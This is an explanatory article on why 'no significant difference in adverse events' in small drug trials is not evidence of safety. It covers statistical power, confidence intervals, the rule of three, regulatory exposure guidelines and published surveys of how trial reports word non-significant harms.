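# Reading non-significant harm results in underpowered drug trials as evidence of safety

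## What does "no significant difference in harms" mean?

Reports of drug trials often say that there was "no significant difference in adverse events", or something similar. This often isn't evidence that the drug is safe, although doctors, journalists and patients tend to read it that way. Researchers usually choose the number of patients so that they can detect a benefit, and that number may be much too small to detect an uncommon harm. In a trial like that, they would probably have reported no significant difference whether or not the drug caused such a harm.

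The phrase rests on a handful of statistical terms, and one small trial is enough to explain all of them.

### A trial of clopidogrel

Some people have a hole in the wall between the upper chambers of the heart. Doctors can close it with a device passed through a blood vessel, but about 15% of patients then develop migraines. A Canadian team led by the cardiologist Josep Rodés-Cabau wanted to know whether clopidogrel, a drug that makes blood less likely to clot, would prevent these migraines. NEJM Journal Watch noted that the makers of clopidogrel and of the closure device helped fund the work.

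The American College of Cardiology's *Clopidogrel for the Prevention of New-Onset Migraine Headache Following Transcatheter Closure* (2015) describes a randomised trial in which all 171 patients took aspirin for three months. 84 of them also took clopidogrel, and 87 took a placebo, a dummy pill. In a randomised trial, patients are assigned to groups by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. If they differ at the end by more than luck can easily explain, the drug is the likely cause. The team had chosen the number of migraine days per month as the efficacy endpoint, the outcome used to judge whether the drug worked. By that measure it did, with 0.4 days on clopidogrel and 1.4 on placebo.

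The researchers also counted adverse events, meaning any unwanted medical occurrences during the trial, whether or not the drug caused them. Some come from the illness itself, as the reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes, so a count means little unless it is compared with the count in the other group. Here 14 patients on clopidogrel (16.7%) had at least one adverse event, against 19 on placebo (21.8%). The researchers reported a difference of −5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −17 to 6.6, p = 0.44) and concluded: "No significant increase in adverse events was observed." *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* (Phillips, Hazell and colleagues, 2019), a survey of reports in leading medical journals, uses this passage as an example.

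The conclusion is true. The trouble lies in how little it commits anyone to.

Even if clopidogrel had no effect on adverse events, chance would leave the two groups slightly uneven. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed, assuming that the drug has no effect and that the rest of the statistical model is correct. A p-value of 0.44 means that if the drug did nothing, about 44 in 100 such trials would produce a gap at least this big in one direction or the other. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is 0.05 or less, and non-significant when it is higher. So a non-significant result means that the data would be unsurprising if the drug made no difference. The same data would also be unsurprising under many other assumptions, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain at length in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals,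 and power*. Halsey (2025) states in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a p-value can count against "no difference" but never in its favour.

In a trial this small, a difference in harms has to be large to be statistically significant. If twice as many clopidogrel patients had had an adverse event, 28 instead of 14, and the placebo group had stayed at 19, the rates would have been a third on clopidogrel and 22% on placebo. A standard test would then give a p-value of about 0.09, so the researchers could have published the same conclusion word for word.

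### What the data leave open

A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. More exactly, a 95% interval collects every effect size that a test with the 0.05 cut-off would fail to reject. (The "95%" describes the method over many uses: if the assumptions hold, 95% of such intervals contain the true value. Greenland and colleagues warn against reading it as a 95% chance for any single interval.)

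The confidence interval for clopidogrel runs from 17 percentage points fewer adverse events to 6.6 points more. The result is non-significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a rise of 6 points. A test of the hypothesis that clopidogrel raises the rate of adverse events by 6 points would also have been non-significant, and that would not have confirmed a 6-point rise. Inferring that the difference is zero because it is "not significantly different from zero" is the same mistake. Phillips and colleagues complain that the researchers ignored this interval in their conclusion, although it allowed for a rise of nearly 7 points. Such a rise would take the rate from 21.8% to about 28%, or one extra patient with an adverse event for every 15 who take the drug.

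The trial's best single estimate is a fall in adverse events overall, and values near the middle of the interval fit the data better than values at its ends. A fall is therefore a better guess than a rise, though not a very safe one.

The same comparison is often expressed as a relative risk, which is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the control group. Here that is 16.7 divided by 21.8, or about 0.76, an estimated reduction in adverse events of about a quarter. The 95% interval calculated from the same counts runs from about 0.41 to 1.42, so the data are consistent with a drug that more than halves the risk or one that raises it by about 40%.

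A false negative is a non-significant result when a real effect exists. Power is the probability, before a study starts, that it will give a significant result if a real effect of a stated size exists. Phillips and colleagues calculated that, with 171 patients, the trial had 13% power to detect a difference as large as the one observed. If clopidogrel shifted the rate by five points, roughly seven out of eight trials like this one would fail to find a significant difference. A study is underpowered when it has too few participants or events to detect an effect of the size that matters, as this one clearly did.

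The 13% power figure adds no new evidence to the p-value of 0.44 because, as Greenland and colleagues point out, power calculated from the observed result is only the p-value in another form. It is more useful to calculate power for a harm large enough to matter to patients. If clopidogrel truly raised the rate of adverse events by ten percentage points, so that one patient in ten had an adverse event they would otherwise have avoided, a trial with these numbers would reach significance only about three times in ten.

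Another problem with "any adverse event" as a measure is that it lumps all harms together. The harm a doctor would expect from clopidogrel is bleeding, and the US drug regulator, the FDA, tells prescribers to warn patients about it. The trial's difference in bleeding went the other way, with minor bleeding in five patients on clopidogrel and one on aspirin alone, and no major bleeding in either group. That difference wasn't significant either. The relative risk is about 5, but its interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 43, which is so wide that it gives almost no information. Yet MDedge's *AHA*, a news report from the American Heart Association meeting where Rodés-Cabau presented the results, described the combination as "about as safe as aspirin alone".

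In another trial of the same two drugs, in nearly 4,900 stroke patients, 23 people (0.9%) on the combination had a major haemorrhage, compared with 10 (0.4%) on aspirin alone (p=0.02). Stroke patients differ from patients with a hole in the heart, and their risk of bleeding may well have differed too, but the result gives a sense of scale. The same difference in risk would cause, on average, fewer than 0.5 extra major haemorrhages in a group of 84.

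### Why "negative" is the wrong word

Researchers commonly call a trial "negative" when it shows no significant difference. Altman and Bland argued against this in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (*BMJ*, 1995), because the word implies that the study has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to provide evidence of one.

The argument against calling non-significant trials "negative" depends on most trials being too small. In a review of 71 trials with p-values above 0.1, only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between the treatments. If nearly every trial had ample power, the label would be imprecise but would rarely mislead readers.

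One trial compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers' own calculation suggested that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. This left a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about existed. A test with the usual cut-off gives a significant result equally often when there is no difference, so the trial's result was almost uninformative on this point. The researchers concluded that the two treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

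Twenty-four trials tested clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect, so the other 19 could be counted as "negative". When researchers pooled the results, deaths were 22% lower with treatment, and the finding was highly significant. According to Altman and Bland, the lack of significance in most of the individual trials led to a long delay before doctors recognized the value of streptokinase. Results that are not significant separately can be significant when combined. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies that each have a p-value of 0.10 but together yield a p-value of 0.01.

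The label "negative" is still in use, and *Negative and neutral results matter in abdominal wall surgery* (2026) had to explain to surgeons that "negative", "neutral" and "null" are not interchangeable, and that none of them means that two treatments are equivalent. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* (2026) reanalysed 130 negative trials. Among 113 non-significant outcomes that the trials had reported as ratios, 23 had a probability above 90% that the treatment was better than the control. The other 90 lacked such strong support, and some of those treatments may well do nothing. The word "negative" covers both groups. "Null result" is a better term, as long as it means only that a study found no significant effect.

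### Why the mistake is worse for harms

The octreotide and streptokinase trials were about benefits. Misreading a non-significant result does limited damage there, because a doctor who sees a non-significant benefit treats the drug as not shown to work and doesn't prescribe it. Patients may miss out on a useful drug, as they did with streptokinase, but doctors still require evidence that a drug works before prescribing it.

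If a non-significant result is treated as showing no effect, uncertainty about benefit counts against a drug, but uncertainty about harm lets it go ahead. A smaller trial therefore makes it harder to claim that a drug works and easier to claim that it is safe. Perversely, a company could improve its chances of a clean-looking comparison of adverse events by enrolling fewer people.

The conventional error rates make this worse. In E9, its guidance on trial statistics, the FDA says researchers usually hold the chance of a false positive to 5% or less and accept a 10 to 20% chance of a false negative. This is sensible when testing for a benefit, since a false positive means that patients take a useless drug. When testing for a harm, a false positive means a needless warning, while a false negative means that patients take a drug that injures them. The strict limit then protects the drug, and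 the chance of missing the harm often has no limit because nobody chose the sample size with that harm in mind. E9 describes later-phase trials as generally lacking power to find new adverse effects, and calls the false negative "usually of more concern" in the analysis of safety.

Altman and Bland saw the asymmetry too. They thought it usually reasonable to reject a new treatment without positive evidence for it, but doubted that a lack of evidence could justify inaction where public health was at stake, as with the possible transmission of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (mad cow disease) from cows. Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, trace the idea to a 1965 lecture by Hill, a British medical statistician, who called for "differential standards before we convict". (This is Carl Phillips, not the Rachel Phillips of the adverse-event survey.)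 Hill would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence of harm, but wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes.

Phillips and Goodman reject presuming every drug harmful until someone proves otherwise, because that is also a decision based on ignorance. Their example comes from a subject Hill wrote about, drugs for morning sickness. Bendectin was popular, then left the market, and later regained its reputation. Trials also produce false alarms easily, because researchers record dozens of kinds of adverse event. If they test each one at the 0.05 cut-off, about one in twenty will look significant by chance even when the drug does nothing. And since nobody can prove that a risk is exactly zero, a rule that required such proof would keep every drug off the market.

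These objections don't apply to a more modest rule, that anyone who claims a drug is safe should provide evidence for it. *Designing Clinical Trials for Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions for Tinnitus* reserves "safety" for substantive evidence that harm is absent and uses "harms" for what trials normally count. In its guidance, the FDA likewise says that a specific claim that two drugs are equally safe needs support similar to that for an efficacy claim, and it calls inferring equivalence from a non-significant test "inappropriate". By that standard, the clopidogrel researchers could have reported a change somewhere between a 17-point decrease and a 6.6-point increase, and left doctors and patients to judge whether a 6.6-point increase was too much.

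## How many patients does it take to detect a harm?

The clopidogrel trial was large enough to show a fall in migraine days but far too small to settle much about bleeding. This is not unusual, because detecting an uncommon harm can take more than a hundred times as many patients as detecting a common benefit.

### One invented drug

Suppose a company is testing a drug for arthritis pain. Over the few months of the trial, 40% of patients on placebo will get useful relief, and the company hopes for 55% on the drug. About 1 in 1,000 of these patients would have a heart attack in that time without the drug. The drug doubles this to 2 in 1,000, though nobody knows it yet.

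The company's statistician has to settle four things before choosing a size. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, list them as the acceptable false-positive rate, the power, the smallest difference that matters, and how much the outcome varies. The usual choices for the first two are 5% and 80%. For a yes-or-no outcome the variation follows from the rates themselves, and a standard approximation for the number of patients in each arm (each group of the trial) is

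n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates in the two arms. The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 cut-off: a difference is significant when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, a standard error being the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference. The 0.84 comes from the 80% power. If the true difference lies 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off, four trials in five will land on the right side of it.

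For pain relief, the term in square brackets is 0.4875 and the squared difference is 0.0225, so n is about 170. For heart attacks, the term in square brackets is 0.002995 and the squared difference is 0.000001, so n is about 23,500. Hickey and colleagues give a slightly more elaborate formula, which raises n for pain relief to 173 and leaves n for heart attacks about the same.

The difference in heart attacks is 150 times smaller than the difference in pain relief. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so this alone multiplies the number by 22,500. Rare outcomes also vary less, which divides it by about 163. The trial therefore needs about 138 times as many patients, or 47,000 instead of 340.

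No company would run the larger trial to test a painkiller. In the smaller one, each patient on the drug has a 99.8% chance of avoiding a heart attack, so the chance that all 170 avoid one is 0.998^170, or 71%. For the placebo group, the figure is 84%. Multiplying the two gives a 60% chance that the researchers would truthfully report no heart attacks in either group. Most of the rest of the time, they would report exactly one, and in a third of those cases it would be in the placebo group.

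For the difference in heart attacks to be significant, the researchers would need at least six on the drug and none on placebo. If the drug did nothing, each heart attack would be equally likely to happen in either arm, like a coin toss. Five tosses in a row come up the same way one time in 16, a p-value of about 0.06. Six do so one time in 32, or about 0.03. Beasley and Tamura get the same two p-values in *What We Know and Do Not Know by Conventional Statistical Standards* from a formal test on arms of 5,000 and 6,000 patients. With 170 patients per arm and a true rate of 2 in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least six heart attacks on the drug and none on placebo is about one in a million, so the researchers were almost certain to find no significant difference.

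### Counting events instead of patients

The table applies the first formula to other harms. It gives the patients needed in each arm for 80% power at the usual cut-off.

| Rate without the drug | Relative risk 1.5 | Relative risk 2 | Relative risk 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 683 | 197 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 7,750 | 2,320 | 766 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78,400 | 23,500 | 7,830 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 785,000 | 235,000 | 78,500 |
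| Events needed in both arms together, for a rare harm | 196 | 71 | 31 |

A trial with 170 patients per arm is slightly too small to reliably detect a doubling in the rate of a harm, even one that affects one patient in ten. If the harm is ten times rarer, detecting a doubling takes about ten times as many patients.

The number of events needed to detect a given relative risk barely changes as the harm gets rarer. In the 47,000-patient trial, the researchers would expect about 71 heart attacks, 47 on the drug and the rest on placebo. If heart attacks were ten times rarer, they would need 470,000 patients and would again expect about 71. For rare harms, the required number of events is roughly 7.85 × ((RR + 1) ÷ (RR − 1))², where RR is the relative risk. The formula doesn't include the number of patients. Hickey and colleagues note that one of the standard sample size formulas for studies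 that follow patients over time also gives a number of events rather than people. For the same reason, researchers who want to rule out a harm plan their trials around event counts.

A trial can therefore be very large and still provide little information about a harm. PROactive, a trial of the diabetes drug pioglitazone, had 5,238 patients, and 20 of them developed bladder tumours, 14 on pioglitazone and 6 in the control group. A standard test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.07. One of the control group's tumours was benign, and Singh and Loke (2012), in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, report that excluding it gives a relative risk of 2.83 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 7.85) and a p-value of 0.04, which makes the result statistically significant. They describe the trial as "conclusive proof" that pioglitazone causes bladder cancer. That seems too strong a claim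 to base on 19 tumours, but they are surely right that the result deserved an earlier warning than it got.

Anything that lowers the number of recorded events lowers a trial's power, even if enrolment stays the same. Enrolling healthy people has this effect. Singh and Loke's example is varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. Its developers largely left out smokers with heart disease, who were the most likely to have heart attacks during the trials. Failing to look carefully for harms also lowers power. If doctors miss half the heart attacks in each arm, the trial has about as much power as one half its size.

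Researchers can also raise the number of events by grouping related harms, as *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1* (Qureshi, Mayo-Wilson and Li, 2021) suggests. A trial with too few heart attacks to detect an increase may have enough heart attacks, strokes and cardiac deaths combined. This works when the drug raises the risk of every harm in the group, but if it raises only one, the others add noise. "Any adverse event" in the clopidogrel trial was an extreme case of this problem.

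### When nobody has the event

The commonest result for a rare harm in a small trial is zero cases, and there is a quick way to work out how much reassurance that gives. Call the true risk per patient p. The chance that a single patient escapes is 1 − p, and the chance that n patients all escape is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Now look for the risk at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

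(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

If none of n people has the event, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The risk could still be as high as 1 in 100 after 300 patients without a case, 1 in 1,000 after 3,000, and 1 in 10,000 after 30,000. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule for doctors in 1983 in *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for samples of more than 30, though it's only slightly off at 20.

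If none of 170 patients taking the invented drug has a heart attack, the upper limit for the heart attack rate is about 18 per 1,000. That is nearly nine times the true rate on the drug.

Eypasch, a surgeon, objected to colleagues who boasted of series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. He and his co-authors took well-known series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a damaged major blood vessel. The upper limits on the risk of such an injury ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, with the highest limit coming from a series of only a couple of dozen operations. One of the papers called keyhole surgery the method of choice for appendicitis, and Eypasch and his co-authors thought such claims "premature or even irresponsible" when they rested on a single study.

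The 12% limit is the worst rate of death or permanent injury that fits the data reasonably well. It's high because the series is small, and it doesn't mean that the operation's true rate was 12%.

(Some statisticians use 3.7/n. An ordinary 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the top. Bland, in *Detecting a single event*, takes the first approach and gives an upper limit of 0.37% for 1,000 patients without a case, where the rule of three gives 0.3%. Hardly any decision should turn on the difference.)

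Regulators use the same arithmetic. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline agreed between Europe, Japan and the United States, covers drugs for long-term use in conditions that aren't life-threatening. It calls for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug across all trials before approval. By the rule of three, a harm that none of them has had could still affect 1 in 500. The guideline states that testing before approval isn't expected to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000.

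In practice, the number of patients studied before approval is about what the guideline asks for. Among medicines approved in Europe between 2000 and 2010, the median was 1,708 patients for standard medicines and 438 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013, *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*). A harm that nobody had in a group of 1,708 could still affect about 1 in 570 patients, and one that nobody had in a group of 438 could affect about 1 in 146.

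### Does the drug cause it?

The rule of three gives an upper limit on how common an event could be among people who take the drug. It doesn't show whether the drug makes the event more common. To find that out, researchers need a control group and usually far more patients.

In the small arthritis trial, nobody in either arm had a heart attack, so the upper limit is 18 per 1,000 on both the drug and placebo. The drug might have doubled the risk or halved it. The relative risk can't be calculated because it would be zero divided by zero, and Beasley and Tamura point out that researchers who later pool several trials by comparing ratios have to drop a trial like this one.

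The number of patients needed depends heavily on how often the event happens without the drug. Suppose three drugs each cause one extra case per 1,000 patients. If the event never happens without the drug, Beasley and Tamura calculate that a trial needs 7,905 patients per arm for 80% power. If it happens to 1 in 1,000 people anyway, as with the invented drug, the number is about 23,500. If it happens to 5 in 1,000 anyway, they calculate 87,851. The number rises because the extra cases are harder to detect when more cases occur without the drug. Beasley and Tamura consider even the smallest of these trials impossible in practice for psychiatric drugs.

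Researchers may not need a significance test when an event almost never happens without the drug. The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* guidance gives severe liver injury and aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, as examples. A few well-documented cases with no other likely explanation are a warning sign even without a control group, because the expected number without the drug is essentially zero in any trial of feasible size. Researchers need a control group for events that patients have anyway, such as sudden death in people with heart disease.

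A drug that slightly raises the risk of a common illness can be harder to catch than one that causes a very unusual illness, and it may well injure more people. Suppose an arthritis drug raises the risk of a heart attack over the length of a trial from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. If 1,500 people took it before approval, about three would have a heart attack, which would raise little suspicion because some people with arthritis have heart attacks anyway. Even with another 1,500 people on placebo for comparison, the chance of a statistically significant difference would be only about 2%. If a million people then took the drug for as long as the trial patients did, it would cause about 1,000 extra heart attacks.

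### Harms that take time

More patients don't help if the harm hasn't had time to appear. A six-month trial of a drug that causes cancer after three years will miss the cancers whether it has 170 patients per arm or 170,000. Researchers often add up patient-years, the total time patients spent on the drug, and this can hide the problem. Following 12,000 people for a month or 1,000 people for a year gives 1,000 patient-years either way, but the one-month study can't detect a harm that takes two months to develop.

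The ICH guideline recommends treating 300 to 600 patients for six months and only 100 for a year, because most drug reactions first appear within a few months. That seems reasonable, but the guideline also states that some serious reactions may appear later, and that if none of the 100 patients has one, this rules out only a one-year rate above 3%. Suppose a drug seriously harms 2% of patients, always between the sixth and twelfth months. There is a 13% chance that none of the 100 would have the reaction, and the other 1,400 could not reveal it because they would have stopped treatment too early. Of the long-term medicines that Duijnhoven and colleagues examined, 58% had been given for a full year to fewer than 1,000 patients.

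Pooling trials doesn't necessarily make a harm easier to detect. Singh and Loke warn against combining trials of a few months with longer ones when the possible harm is cancer. The short trials add patients who could not yet have developed it, which dilutes any difference.

Investigators can also be too strict about timing. The PROactive investigators at first excluded 11 of the 20 bladder tumours because they had appeared within a year, which the investigators thought was too soon for the drug to have caused them. That left six on pioglitazone and three in the control group, a difference far from significant. Singh and Loke disagreed with the exclusion because a drug might speed up an existing cancer, and they thought a year could be long enough for that. Nobody knew the right delay, and whether there was a signal depended on which delay was chosen.

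### Power worked out afterwards

The calculations so far are for planning a trial. Many researchers also calculate power after a non-significant result, to help them interpret it. In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) list articles in 19 journals that recommend some version of this, and two of the journals asked authors for it. Hoenig and Heisey argue that the whole practice is a mistake.

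Observed power is the chance that a trial would get a significant result if the true effect were exactly the one it observed. It is only the p-value in another form, so a high figure doesn't show that the trial would have caught an effect if there was one. The clopidogrel trial's p-value of 0.44, for example, corresponds to a difference 0.77 standard errors from zero. If that was the true difference, a repeat of the trial would have to overshoot it by 1.19 standard errors to reach the significance threshold of 1.96, and the chance of that is about 12%. This is within a point of the published observed power of 13%, and the calculation doesn't use the number of patients or adverse events.

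A p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of about 50%, a p-value of 0.06 gives 47%, and a p-value of 0.90 gives 5%. With ordinary tests, a non-significant result never has a high observed power, so researchers can never use observed power to show that they found nothing "despite high power."

Worse, a trial with a p-value of 0.06 has about nine times the observed power of one with a p-value of 0.90. Under this method, the first result therefore counts as better evidence that no effect exists, even though its data fit "no effect" much less well. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

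Calculating power for an effect that would matter to patients, instead of for the observed effect, seems more sensible, but Hoenig and Heisey show that it can also mislead. In their example, a study gives an estimate of 2, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 4.01, so it narrowly misses significance. The study had 97% power to detect a true effect of 4, so someone reasoning from power would conclude that an effect of 4 was very unlikely. But 4 is inside the confidence interval, so the data don't rule it out. The power calculation doesn't use the study's estimate, which was halfway between 0 and 4.

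It is still fair to call the clopidogrel trial underpowered for a ten-point rise in adverse events, because that describes what the trial could detect. Using the power figure to infer the true size of the effect would be a fallacy, since the confidence interval estimates that directly. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that the usual warnings blur this distinction, and that critics treat any power calculation made after the data as suspect. The date of the calculation shouldn't matter. A trial with 170 patients per arm has about a one-in-a-million chance of detecting a doubled risk of heart attack, whether that is calculated before the trial starts or ten years after it ends.

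## How often do trial reports present non-significant harms as reassurance?

Researchers often test for harms in trials that are far too small to detect them, and many then call the drug "well tolerated". No survey of drug trials seems to have counted how many reports treat a non-significant harm as reassurance. Several have counted related things, such as how many reports include these tests and how authors describe non-significant results in general.

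### Tests without enough patients

The best figures come from the survey by Phillips and colleagues that supplied the clopidogrel example. They read 184 reports of randomised drug trials published in the *BMJ*, *JAMA*, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* between September 2015 and September 2016, leaving out trials whose main purpose was to measure safety. Of these reports, 86 (47%) gave p-values for yes-or-no harms, although the trials lacked the power for such tests. Only 37 (20%) gave the difference between the groups in any of these harms with a confidence interval, which shows how large the difference might be.

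The median trial had 556 patients, or 278 per arm if split equally between two arms. To reliably detect an increase in a harm from 1 patient in 100 to 2 in 100, a trial would need about 2,320 patients per arm.

Some of the p-values behind the 47% will have been significant, and some trial authors will have given a non-significant one without drawing any conclusion from it, so the 47% isn't the share of reports that were misleading. Phillips and colleagues judged most of the reports balanced, but wrote that "many" included general statements such as "the intervention was well tolerated" or "the intervention exhibited a good safety profile", which trial authors often based on tests they hadn't planned in advance. Phillips and colleagues didn't say how many reports did this. They expected practice to be worse outside these four journals.

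Researchers have counted underpowered trials since the 1970s, in fields from hand surgery to dermatology. Tsang, Colley and Lynd (2009) extended this work to harms in *Inadequate statistical power to detect clinically significant differences in adverse event rates*. They asked whether published trials could detect differences in adverse events large enough to matter clinically, and found the power inadequate.

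In 2013, another group published a similar analysis of five common medicines at the time they reached the market: risperidone, sertraline, donepezil, strontium ranelate and slow-release tramadol. The group found 12 published trials, which reported 150 adverse events, and calculated the power to detect each difference between drug and placebo. The power was below 80% for 122 of the events (81%). Half of the trials had less than 80% power for every event they reported. Even among very common events, those affecting at least one patient in ten, the trials reached 80% power for only 10 of 19.

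The 81% figure comes from a flawed method. The researchers used observed power, which Hoenig and Heisey warned against and which Greenland (2012) criticizes for counting the same data twice. An observed power of 80% corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005, so the finding means only that four-fifths of the differences had p-values above 0.005. Trials of a drug that caused none of these events would score just as badly on this measure, however large they were. Tsang and colleagues' method is better because it starts from a difference large enough to matter.

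Better methods have been available for years. Phillips, Sauzet and Cornelius (2020), in *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data*, found 73 of them in 44 articles. Twenty of those articles came from authors working in industry, so drug companies evidently have people who know how to use such methods. Journal articles still relied mainly on simple tables of counts and percentages. In 2024, *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* still described significance tests as a common way to compare harms. Phillips and Cornelius (2025), in *Trials special series*, report "minimal change" in the analysis of harms over a decade in which other parts of trial design developed quickly. These are experts' descriptions rather than new counts, so the 47% is still the best figure, though the trials behind it are about ten years old.

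### How authors describe non-significant results

In *A review of high impact journals*, Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) examined how the abstracts of 50 trials worded their conclusions. The trials were published in four leading journals between 2017 and 2020, and each had a non-significant result for its primary outcome (the main one the researchers set out to measure). Two of the three reviewers independently classified each conclusion.

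| Conclusion of the abstract | Trials |
|---|---|
| The treatments did not differ | 28 (56%) |
| The difference was not significant, with no further interpretation | 19 (38%) |
| One treatment was better anyway | 2 (4%) |
| The result was inconclusive | 1 (2%) |

Nearly all the abstracts (48 of 50) gave a confidence interval, so the researchers had calculated the range of plausible effects and then ignored it. ORBITA, one of the trials that Hemming and colleagues discuss, compared opening a narrowed heart artery with a placebo procedure in 230 patients with angina. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a 30-second gain in exercise time. They observed a gain of 16.6 seconds, with an interval from a loss of 8.9 seconds to a gain of 42 seconds. Although that interval included a 30-second gain, they concluded that the procedure did not increase exercise time more than a placebo did.

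Hemming and colleagues didn't check how many of the 50 intervals ruled out effects that mattered, so some of the 28 claims of no difference may have been correct. But only four of the 50 abstracts included any justification.

All 50 trials set out to show that one treatment was better than another, so these figures concern efficacy, not adverse events. They are still relevant to harms because authors wrote "no effect" even when this counted against the treatment they were testing, which suggests that the misreading isn't purely self-serving. Hemming and colleagues think that everyone involved wants a definite answer, and that editors sometimes insist on the language of significance against the authors' better judgement. *Interpretation of statistical findings in randomised trials*, a 2024 survey of statisticians, lists lack of knowledge and the wish to publish in a prestigious journal as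 other possible reasons for the misreading.

Some authors may also interpret non-significance in whichever way suits their hypothesis. In *Heed the data when results are not significant*, Hewitt, Mitchell and Torgerson (2008) examined trials whose findings did not support the researchers' hypothesis. They were concerned that authors who miss a hoped-for benefit may blame a modest sample size or call the result "borderline", while authors whose result points the wrong way may play it down by stressing that it isn't significant. Authors do often present missed benefits favourably. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (2019) covered 93 trials with non-significant primary outcomes and found spin, meaning wording that makes a result look better than it is, in 57% of the abstracts. Both papers dealt with main outcomes, though, and neither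 surveyed how the same authors describe non-significant benefits and non-significant harms, which would be needed to show a double standard.

Researchers can also describe a non-significant harm well. RIGHT-2, a trial in 1,149 people with a suspected stroke, tested glyceryl trinitrate, a drug that widens blood vessels. The odds of a poor outcome were 25% higher on the drug, with a 95% interval from 3% lower to 60% higher (p = 0.08). The researchers described a range from a trivial benefit to a "clinically significant hazard" rather than writing "no significant difference", and Hemming and colleagues cite this as good practice.

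Other researchers have counted outright claims of safety in the abstracts of systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question. Their checklists of spin include an entry for claiming safety based on non-significant results, as in *The presence of spin is commonly found in the abstracts*, a 2025 survey of reviews of robot-assisted knee surgery. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* (2022) found only one such claim in 105 abstracts. *Spin on adverse effects in abstracts of systematic reviews of orthodontic interventions* (2023) found spin about harms in 40 of 98 abstracts, but in 36 of those the main fault was misleading reporting rather than misinterpretation. Reviews have more data than single trials, and their authors may have less at stake, so trial reports could well be worse. Still, these counts are a reason not to assume that outright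 claims of safety are widespread.

### From "no significant difference" to "safe"

Authors describe non-significant harms in many ways, some of which go much further beyond the data than others. Suppose 8 of 200 patients on a drug get a serious infection, compared with 4 of 200 on placebo. The relative risk is 2, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 6.5 and a p-value of about 0.24. The table starts with the wording closest to the data.

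| Wording | What it claims | Is it justified here? |
|---|---|---|
| "No significant difference in infections" | The p-value was above 0.05 | Yes |
| "No evidence of an increase" | Nothing in the data points towards harm | No, the data point weakly towards harm |
| "Infection rates were similar" | The observed rates were close | Hardly, since one was double the other |
| "The drug did not increase infections" | The drug doesn't have this effect | No, the data are compatible with a sixfold increase |
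| "The drug was well tolerated" | Patients could put up with the drug's effects | The comparison of infections can't settle it |
| "The drug is safe" | The drug causes no harm serious enough to worry about | No, and the trial was too small to look for most harms |

The word "significant" can mislead because it also means "important". Hemming and colleagues found that many reports used the word without making its meaning clear. In the survey by Phillips and colleagues, one report's entire account of harms was that "there were no significant adverse events related to the procedure".

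"Similar" is the most defensible of the others when the observed rates are close, but it describes only the patients in the trial and leaves out how much the rates could differ in future patients. "No increase" has the same ambiguity. If the drug group happened to have fewer infections, the phrase would be true of the trial, but the trial still wouldn't have shown that the drug doesn't raise the risk of infection.

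"Well tolerated" is a different kind of claim because it doesn't need a comparison. It depends on how bad the adverse events were and how many patients stopped taking the drug. It is also vague enough to fit almost any result. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (2015) cites a study in which patients switched overnight from ropinirole tablets to rotigotine patches. The abstract called the switch "well tolerated", although 45 of the 116 patients had adverse events and 13 stopped treatment because of them.

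### The incentive to stay small

The hypothetical arthritis drug, which doubles the risk of a heart attack, shows why a company might prefer a small trial. With 340 patients, the company could almost certainly report "no significant increase in heart attacks". With 3,000 patients, the chance is still about 98%. With 47,000, it falls to 20%.

If the drug is harmless, the small trial still produces the reassuring sentence almost every time, and the large one does so about 97.5% of the time, because roughly one trial in 40 would show a significant increase by chance. So whether or not the drug is harmful, a larger trial never makes the sentence more likely, and the large one here needs 138 times as many patients.

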